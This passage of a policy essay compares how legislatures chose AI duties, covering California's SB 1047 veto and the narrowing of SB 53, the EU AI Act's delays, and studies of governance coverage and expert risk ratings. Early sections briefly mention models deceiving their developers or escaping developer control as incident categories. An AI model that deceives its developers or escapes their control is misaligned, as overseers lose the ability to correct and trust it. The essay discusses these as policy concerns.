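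### Knowing when a search has failed

Legislatures get poorer feedback than the man looking for his keys. If he could not tell that a search had failed, he would never leave the lamp, because it would look like the better choice every time, by 0.18 to 0.08.

Incident reports are the closest thing legislators have to a signal of failure, but a year without any is hard to interpret. There may have been no incidents, or developers may have missed them or chosen not to report them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. What gets reported also depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. A model could therefore escape its developer's control without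 appearing in the state's records if nobody was hurt.

From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to send legislators an anonymised summary of incidents each year, and the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Legislators may learn from these reviews that the law covers the wrong companies, but the reviews don't require anyone to reconsider whether disclosure is enough.

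The analogy also leaves out time, because AI, unlike lost keys, changes while legislators deliberate. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. The working group draws a similar warning from the history of the internet. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines in a day, although researchers had known for years about the kind of weaknesses it exploited. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the insecure design became too entrenched to replace. If legislators may not get a third attempt at regulation, aiming the second at the wrong problem is a more serious mistake.

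Amodei has moved beyond disclosure and now wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. The main evidence he gives is Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. His change of mind follows the sequence that supporters of transparency recommend. However, the abilities of his own company's model persuaded him, and he does not credit any disclosure law with producing the evidence.

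### Who checks the documents, and who acts on them

Critics object that disclosure is useless unless someone can check what is disclosed and act on it. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that takes the place of substantial change. In response to this objection, Bommasani and colleagues recommend publishing documents publicly, so that journalists and researchers can read them as well as officials, and making a concrete plan for how later decisions will be based on their contents. SB 53 requires publication, but it allows redactions and keeps risk assessments of models in internal use confidential. It includes no plan for basing later decisions on the documents.

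Few people are qualified to check the documents. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, concedes that "self-assessment is not enough" and that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It proposes that evaluators see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Since a developer could choose a lenient evaluator, a government agency might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan explains in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure risks or who would assess them.

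Even a competent evaluator needs the right information. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes between showing that a safeguard exists and showing that it still works. A developer might truthfully report that employees review all the code its AI agents write. If the agents write more code every month and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviews will get worse while the report remains true. To notice this, an auditor would need to know how much code each reviewer handles, how long staff take to respond to an alert, and how many exceptions to the agents' access restrictions have piled up. AI regulation does not generally require developers to disclose such figures.

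A developer could probably collect most of them from its own records with little effort, so an easy rule could require them. They would give a regulator much better grounds for deciding that disclosure had failed and stricter rules were needed. But the regulator would also need the authority to act. Under SB 53, an official who read an alarming risk assessment could pass the warning on, but could not order the developer to withdraw the model.

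## The view that politics, not difficulty, sets the order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and allowed the attorney general to ask a court to enforce the ban. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which gives no official the power to stop a dangerous model.

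One explanation is that politics set the order. AI companies fought the first bill but could accept the second, and laws against deepfakes passed because deepfakes have identifiable victims and few defenders. A rival explanation is that California did not neglect catastrophic AI risk, because nobody had shown the risk well enough to justify a costly law. The two bills are a good test of both explanations because Senator Scott Wiener introduced both and they went to the same governor.

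### Victims and opponents

Someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake can testify to a committee, and no company wants to defend the image in public. Nobody can name the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The people a safety law saved would never know it had saved them, so they would not thank the legislators who voted for it. But the companies that would have to comply know who they are and roughly what they would pay. If these political differences decide which bills pass, deepfake laws would have come first even if frontier safety were technically simple.

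California's record in September 2024 fits this view. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* contrasts Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with two measures he had recently signed to protect performers from AI copies of themselves. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills in 30 days on "specific, known risks posed by AI". SB 1047 faced "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

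The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, offers a theory of why politics neglects rare catastrophes. In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking a little more. Societies can learn to prevent this by watching the fish disappear and trying different rules until one works. A rare global catastrophe gives them no chance to learn this way. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none. They also respond to a million deaths with little more feeling than to a few. Lawsuits and fines deter ordinary carelessness, but they lose that effect when a disaster would bankrupt the defendant or bring down the courts.

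The public often worries more than experts do about dangers that people have experienced. Wiener thinks the reverse is true of rare catastrophes. If he is right, voters would put little pressure on legislators to address the risks that worry experts most. But because a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely, he does not conclude that governments should take every precaution they can.

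The theory explains weak public demand better than it explains what happened in Sacramento. California's legislators were not indifferent, since an early version of SB 1047 passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Even if both houses passed the bill, opponents could stop it by persuading the governor to veto it.

Deepfake laws are also a poor test of the political explanation, because a victim's testimony both puts pressure on legislators and gives them evidence that the harm is real, so a legislature that cared only about evidence would have passed the same laws.

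### The case that nothing is being neglected

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities of catastrophe implies that a government cannot justify expensive restrictions to citizens who doubt the danger, because it has no estimate they would have reason to accept. The objection does not imply that the risk is small. Bommasani and his sixteen co-authors were more flexible. They wanted strong evidence before highly committal policies, which counts against a ban on releasing models but hardly against a duty to publish test results.

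Newsom's position was closer to theirs. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that SB 1047 did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was asking for evidence about where the technology was heading, which researchers can supply without anyone being hurt.

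If evidence was the real obstacle, people who held this view should accept stronger rules as evidence accumulates, and some have. Bommasani later helped write the report that SB 53 draws on. He told CalMatters in December 2025 that the law would bring much-needed disclosure, but that its effect would depend heavily on the enforcing agencies and their funding. His research group had just found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents, and that companies' transparency scores had fallen on average over the year. Voluntary disclosure was therefore producing less of the evidence he wanted policy to be based on.

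Newsom has moved further. In 2026 his office announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown orders, which are closer to SB 1047 than to the law he signed. He seems to have been responding to evidence, but the politics had also changed. By then the head of at least one leading developer, Anthropic, wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less open to such a change, because better tests of what models can do would not supply the missing record of past catastrophes.

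### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million to train. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) sets out duties for each stage of a model's life.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it. Before using or releasing the model, it had to test for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or, in some categories, at least $500 million of damage. It had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it internally.

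From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance. It would have had 72 hours to report an incident that raised the risk of critical harm, even if none had occurred. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations on audits and on which models the law covered. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the law.

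Some of SB 1047's requirements were hard to meet. A developer had to consider what other people might turn its model into by modifying it after release, and there is no accepted test for when a risk becomes unreasonable. Other requirements, such as publishing the safety protocol, were much easier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the bill mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but it leaves out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which a developer could not satisfy by following a policy it chose itself.

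The maximum fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for the next.

### The veto

Newsom objected to the bill's scope mainly because it selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was making a streetlight argument himself, accusing the legislature of regulating the models that were easy to identify instead of the ones most likely to do harm.

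SB 53, however, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For this reason, three trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted Newsom's veto message against the new bill. He signed it anyway, so the size threshold alone cannot have decided the earlier veto.

A more charitable reading is that Newsom objected to combining a crude threshold with strict duties. He complained that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. As Casper and colleagues argue, a bad proxy for risk does little damage when the law requires only paperwork. On this reading, Newsom was consistent, and SB 53 met his objection by requiring less.

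Newsom also had an apparent economic motive. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. A governor might care about that without being lobbied. The companies' opposition and his stated reasons both favored a veto, and the message doesn't reveal which mattered more. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

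### How SB 53 shrank

The drafting of SB 53 is better evidence, because the legislature recorded the changes and gave a reason for them. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was still strengthening the bill. With the senator's agreement, it added independent audits, lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and required developers to report imminent dangers within 24 hours. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0.

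By September the bill was much narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts and said the senator had made them "to address opposition concerns". The table compares SB 1047 with the July version of SB 53 and the version California enacted.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; developer publishes its reasons | Allowed; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
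| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer states whether it has it | Not mentioned |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | 10% of computing cost; 30% for repeats | $1 million; $10 million for repeats | $1 million |
| Theft of a model | Report if it raises the risk of critical harm | Report | Report if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Outcome goes to the attorney general | Published | Confidential summary goes to the state |

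The remaining requirements were mostly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and the security of its unreleased models. It must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes these requirements as "commonsense guardrails".

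### Difficulty or opposition

Of the duties that were cut, audits are the most likely to have been hard for developers to meet or officials to check, but even for audits, technical difficulty is a weak explanation. People who commented on the working group's draft report said that few qualified auditors existed and that they had no agreed standards to work from. But in July the committee had already postponed the audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, so a shortage of auditors in 2025 was little reason to cancel them.

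The evidence that opposition ended the audit requirement is also fairly thin. The trade associations' letters that the committee printed don't object to audits. The July letter addressed a draft without the requirement, and the requirement had been removed by the time of the September letter. The best evidence is the committee's statement of why the senator removed it.

Technical difficulty had nothing to do with the change in the fines, since a $10 million fine is no harder to calculate than a $1 million one. In their July letter, the trade associations were responding to a draft that contained no amounts, and on enforcement they asked only for time to correct violations and a focus on material failures. The maximum fine still fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the July version reserved the $10 million fine for developers that repeatedly and knowingly endangered people. For an innocent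 paperwork error, the limit was $10,000, and a first offender who corrected the mistake within 30 days would have paid nothing. The enacted law replaced these tiers with fines that vary with the severity of the violation, up to a single limit of $1 million, and it has no grace period. The trade associations objected to both changes in September, without success. Companies therefore face a lower maximum fine for the gravest violations but have lost some protection for trivial ones.

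Even the maximum fine is small for the largest developers. A company needs more than $500 million in revenue to count as a large developer, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The maximum is also a thousandth of the property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under the statute. Victims could still sue, but fines this small are the weak deterrence that Jonathan Wiener had in mind.

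Opponents did argue that incident reports would be hard to produce. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called it "infeasible" for a developer to report on incidents involving systems that other companies controlled. The obvious remedy would have been to exempt those systems. Instead, the legislature narrowed the definition even for thefts from the developer's own computers. If someone steals a model, the developer may well notice, but to know whether it has to report the theft under the enacted law it must find out whether anybody was later hurt as a result. The narrower duty is probably the harder one to apply. (In the separate chapter on whistleblowers, the same statute still counts a theft that causes only property damage.)

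A more sympathetic explanation for the narrowing is the working group's advice to start with a few tightly defined harms. That advice would justify a higher threshold, but it is less clear why the threshold should be physical injury, which may come long after a warning would have been useful.

Technical difficulty explains the treatment of internal use less well. Both versions require the developer to assess the risks of models it uses only within the company, and posting the results online takes no more technical skill than sending a summary to an office in Sacramento. Companies could reasonably fear that publication would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, but the July version already let them redact both.

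The clearest cases are three duties that would have taken almost no effort to meet but are not in the enacted law. The July version of SB 53 required a developer to say whether it could promptly shut down its own models, and to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. It also protected contractors who reported dangers. A company can answer the first question in a sentence and report a crossed threshold in an email. The trade associations had objected to classing contractors as employees, but they suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would have kept them protected. The legislature dropped contractors altogether, so the outside testers who probe models for dangers lost their protection. The committee recorded no specific objection to the other two duties, which may have been cut in a general effort to simplify the bill,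 but a legislature choosing duties for their ease would have kept them.

One difficult duty survived into the enacted law. Since September the bill has required a large developer to "comply with" its framework as well as write, implement and publish it, and the law sets a fine for failing to do so. Officials will find compliance much harder to check than publication, so the measurement view predicts that this duty would be among the first dropped. The political view can explain its survival, because each developer writes its own framework and so decides how much to promise.

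### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Opponents of a safety bill usually call it vague, premature or impossible to follow rather than say they oppose safety. The European Commission, for example, cited missing technical standards as a reason to delay parts of the AI Act. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 53 demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning" for unrealistic scenarios. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing security practices in detail to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. A legislator who removes a duty after reading such objections may be giving in to pressure or may have learned of a real problem with the duty.

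Some of these objections were sound. A detailed description of how a company guards its models could help a thief, and the working group had itself urged caution about revealing specific vulnerabilities. Others were less careful. Chamber of Progress attacked SB 53 for a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which had been in SB 1047 the year before but was not in the July text of SB 53.

One way to tell a real difficulty from a pretext is to see what opponents do once lawmakers remove it. After the September amendments, the trade associations thanked the senator but continued to oppose the bill unless he changed it further. They had objected to publishing detailed safety information. Once the internal-use summaries were confidential, they objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that hackers might steal them from the state. The worry about theft is legitimate, but a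 company could raise it against almost any report to a government.

These opponents also argued that SB 53 should cover small developers whose models were dangerous, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. This doesn't look like a request for an easier law, and the working group's report supports it. But granting it would have brought start-ups under the bill and created new opposition to it. The legislature did the opposite and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Of the concessions the committee listed, only this one went against what these opponents had asked for, although Chamber of Progress had complained about the burden on smaller companies.

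The bill did not lose its audits for lack of supporters either. The committee's September analysis lists more than 50 organisations in support of the bill, including labour unions, parents' groups and Anthropic, and only nine that opposed it or demanded amendments. The governor had vetoed the senator's previous bill, so the senator had good reason to worry more about another veto than about the vote, though nothing in the committee's account shows that he did.

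Difficulty can also cause opposition. Companies fight a duty harder when compliance would be expensive, so a rule's technical demands may cause it to fail politically. Conversely, an easier rule can attract support. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its letter to the legislature praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and said that it would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. Difficulty and opposition may therefore be parts of a single explanation for SB 1047's ban on release. The two can be separated only for duties that are easy but unwelcome, such as writing a sentence about whether a company can switch off its own models.

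## Which AI duties came first, and which risks the laws cover

California's two bills show how one legislature chose between hard duties and easy ones. Finding out whether easy duties generally come first requires comparing dates across many laws. The European Union's AI Act is a good place to begin because it includes bans, safety duties for powerful models, labeling rules and rules for high-risk uses, each with its own starting date.

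### The European timetable

The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in the summer of 2026. The dates below come from *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and Council's amending regulation.

| Starting date | Duties | Date before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight banned practices; AI literacy for staff | Same |
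| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, including systemic risk (enforced from 2 August 2026) | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot notices and deepfake labels; machine-readable marks from newly released systems | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None (new duty) |
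| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 |

The bans took effect 18 months before the labelling rules, and the duties on systemic risk a year before. But the Commission could not fine a model's developer until 2 August 2026, so enforcement of the systemic-risk duties and the labelling rules began on the same day.

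The early bans were substantive rules, but most companies could obey them without changing anything because they had never done what the bans prohibit. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the eight banned practices, which include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or students. Checking compliance is harder, since an inspector cannot tell from outside whether an employer runs emotion-recognition software on its video calls. None of the eight bans is aimed mainly at the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 defines.

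The original order is weak evidence of what legislators prefer, because they passed all these duties in a single law. The 2026 amendment is better evidence, because by then they knew which duties were causing trouble and had to choose which to postpone.

### What the amendment postponed

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A footnote in the regulation dates the Parliament's vote to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June, and the Council's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the second date. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which appears to be a mistake. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The amendment entered into force on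 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That was six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied.

Some duties got no delay at all. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, points out that the postponement did not extend to chatbot notices or deepfake labels. Machine-readable marks got four more months, and only for systems already on the market. High-risk AI in products got 12 more months and stand-alone high-risk systems got 16. (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, counts 17, which is one too many.)

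Harder duties tend to have longer delays under the amendment, which is what one would expect from a legislature that regulates the technically easy first. A chatbot notice is easier to provide than a robust machine-readable mark. The maker of a high-risk hiring tool has to manage the tool's risks, write technical documentation and put the tool through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

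But the postponed rules deal mostly with everyday harms, such as unfair or mistaken decisions about job applicants, students and borrowers. They also cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill people. The European amendment delayed many of the harder duties while keeping the easier ones on schedule, but it did not change the dates for the rules on systemic risk, which cover catastrophic harms.

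Some effects of the delay will be permanent. The Act exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, until its maker significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool released in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old timetable, but its maker can now keep selling it after December 2027 without complying, unless the design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Software changes often, so many tools may lose the exemption quickly. Older generative systems have no such exemption and had to mark their output by 2 December 2026.

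Raposo, by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators should have reduced those demands, not just delayed them. Lewis Silkin likewise advises companies that the underlying obligations have not changed and take a long time to prepare for.

### The missing standards

The official reason for the delay was partly technical. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and a harmonised standard turns them into steps that a firm can follow. A firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, the firm has to work out for itself how robust or accurate its system must be, and the authorities may disagree.

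In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the August deadline the Commission set when it revised its request in June 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development that month. By then legislators had postponed the rules.

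According to the recitals to the amendment, member states were also at fault because they were slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. Companies can follow the rules just as easily without these authorities, but nobody can check whether they do.

The Commission had wanted to tie the law even more closely to technical progress. Under its proposal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules would have started within six or 12 months of the Commission deciding that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules can start even if standards are still missing, unless legislators move the dates again.

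Missing standards cannot be the whole explanation, because the duties on general-purpose models have no harmonised standards either. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead, although following the code does not create the same presumption of conformity. These duties still started on schedule, probably in part because only a few companies make the most powerful models and a single EU body, the AI Office, supervises them. A loosely worded rule is easier to introduce when the regulator can talk to everyone it covers. The high-risk rules apply to many more firms, under national authorities that some countries had not yet set up.

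The amendment also strengthened enforcement by letting the AI Office inspect business premises, order companies to give it access to their AI systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. These powers apply to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Legislators would have had little reason to add these powers if they had wanted only easy rules.

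### A hard ban with a short deadline

The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban is difficult to comply with, and companies were given only five months after its adoption to prepare. The Commission had not proposed it. According to Lewis Silkin, the Parliament introduced it during negotiations. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

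Part of the ban is simple, since an app that advertises that it can undress people in photographs is easy to identify. But the ban also applies to general image generators if they foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and their providers lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Labelling the images as artificial would not be enough. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and the provider must respond when people find ways around them.

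In one regulation, legislators gave the makers of hiring tools 16 more months, partly because the standards were unfinished, but gave the makers of image generators five months to meet a new technical requirement that had no standard. Politics explains this difference better than technical difficulty does, because the victims of intimate deepfakes had just been in the news. The ban may have been less burdensome for the largest developers than it looks, because many of them already filtered sexual content.

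### China, South Korea and a comparison from 2025

China required labels earlier. Its 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that AI generates or alters, took effect in January 2023 and require labels on content that could mislead the public. Further measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and labels in a file's metadata. Of the jurisdictions compared here, China best fits the claim that governments start with labels. But its government also controls what citizens publish, which gives it other reasons to trace content, so officials may not have chosen labels because they were easy.

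South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It covers both labels and risk assessment, so neither duty came first there.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their fifteen process goals. The table shows eight of those goals for five jurisdictions and leaves out measures that they marked as only proposed. The other two jurisdictions, Britain and the United States, required none of the eight.

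| Duty on developers | Fully required | Partly required |
|---|---|---|
| Register models | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| Assess risks internally | Brazil, EU, South Korea | China |
| Label AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Report incidents | Brazil, EU | None |
| Report on plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil, China, South Korea |
| Document security measures | EU | China |
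| Document shutdown procedures | Brazil | EU |
| Have outsiders assess risks | None | China, EU, South Korea |

Canada, the seventh jurisdiction, had only proposals. On these figures, more jurisdictions fully required internal risk assessments (three) than labels (one). That lead depends partly on Brazil, whose bill Casper and colleagues counted as enacted when only the Senate had passed it. Without Brazil, labels were still not ahead, because the same three jurisdictions had both duties in at least a partial form.

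The comparison has other limits. It records what legislatures had passed, and in February 2025 neither the EU's labelling rules nor the Korean law had taken effect. The American column covers only federal measures, so it omits state laws such as California's on watermarks. The comparison also covers only process rules, so it cannot show whether legislatures prefer them to bans.

Even among process rules, ease only partly explains which ones jurisdictions fully required. Independent assessments are expensive and require outsiders to have access to a model, and no jurisdiction fully required them. Registration is cheap, and three jurisdictions fully required it. Documenting shutdown procedures is also cheap, but only the Brazilian bill fully required it.

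### The American states

The strongest evidence that easy duties come first is in the American states. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers from early 2026. It gives these counts for particular kinds of law:

- Nearly all states ban intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent.
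- More than half either ban deceptive AI-generated election material or require a disclaimer on it.
- Two states, California and New York, had laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Illinois has since become the third.

These state counts exaggerate how much better the laws cover everyday harms than catastrophic ones. An Ohio ban on deepfake intimate images does little when the victim and abuser both live in Texas, so each state has a reason to pass its own. But there are few frontier developers, and a single state can regulate most of them if they do business there. The Institute for Law & AI says that the laws in California and New York are starting to work as a national standard.

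The counts also do not show a simple preference for disclosure, since bans are the most common type of law. The frontier laws rely mainly on disclosure, and states have used both approaches for election deepfakes.

A fairer test is to compare two everyday harms, sexual deepfakes, which are easy to recognise, and algorithmic bias, which is hard to define. A court can usually tell whether a picture shows a particular person undressed. Judging whether a hiring program is biased is much harder, because researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot be satisfied at the same time. Nearly every state now has a deepfake law, but few have laws on algorithmic bias. Colorado passed a broad law in May 2024 but postponed it until at least June 2026. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has a law on discriminatory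 AI in hiring, and California has issued rules on automated employment decisions.

This is close to the comparison needed to show that ease itself affects what legislators do, since both harms are common and already have victims. But ease isn't the only difference between them. The political explanation also applies here, because many employers and banks use automated decisions and would have to pay for compliance. Someone rejected by a program may also never learn that it was biased, which makes the harm harder to measure and makes it less likely that an angry victim will testify.

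Even laws that are easy to pass can be difficult to defend in court. Federal courts have blocked the election deepfake laws of Hawaii and California because their broad wording could restrict satire and parody, which the First Amendment protects. A campaign could add a disclaimer to a video in minutes, but whether a state may require one is a difficult constitutional question.

### What the laws and proposals discuss

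The dates when duties began don't show whether the laws address the most serious risks. The largest attempt to measure this uses AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET to classify the documents by the risks they discuss, using a language model because reading a thousand documents by hand would have taken too long.

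CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents. An expanded version, announced in April 2026, covers more than 1,000. Each document received a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which builds on the results, a document has good coverage of a risk only if it refers to the risk clearly and specifically and describes it in several sentences.

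The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the risks that the most and the fewest documents cover:

| Most documents | Fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

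The most-covered risks are not technically easy to address, since securing an AI system against attack and making it robust are both hard. But governments regulated privacy and security long before modern AI. The MIT researchers suggest that coverage may depend on how mature a subject is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks for it already exist, and how well it fits established regulatory concepts. If so, legislators do favor risks that are easier to regulate, but more because older law offers a starting point than because compliance is easy.

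The neglected risks have little in common. Multi-agent risks are failures that arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or passing on each other's errors. They are new and hard to test for. Environmental harm is not new, and a data centre's electricity use is among the easiest things about AI to measure. The idea that lawmakers first regulate what is easy to measure therefore does not explain why governance documents mostly omit environmental harm.

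A much smaller exercise had partly similar results. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one person's scores, from 0 to 3, for how well 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies cover 29 risks. The average is 0.64, and economic and societal risks score close to zero. Company policies, which are voluntary, score highest on risks from frontier models.

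The MIT results need caution because most of the documents are American, in English and federal, and many are proposals that never became law. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the April report published in the newsletter Learn By Doing With Steven, says that of the documents classed as binding law, only 44 per cent were in force, while 43 per cent were defunct and 12 per cent were still proposals. The archive therefore reflects what American legislators wanted to discuss at least as much as what companies have to do.

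The language model also tended to mistake the general vocabulary of governance for coverage of a risk, which may have pushed "governance failure" towards the top. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026, calls the patterns indicative and says that a systematic check of the classifications is still under way. The scores measure how fully a document discusses a risk, not what it requires, so a bill that describes bioweapons at length and orders a study could score higher than one that bans a dangerous model in a single sentence.

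### What experts consider most serious

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated how severe the risks in their area of expertise would be from 2025 to 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

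Here "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is a hundred times the one in SB 53. The table lists the five risks that the experts rated most severe, assuming governments and companies took no additional measures.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
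|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to release AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order within the table means little, because the severity scores differ by only 0.05. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. In a second scenario, where governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

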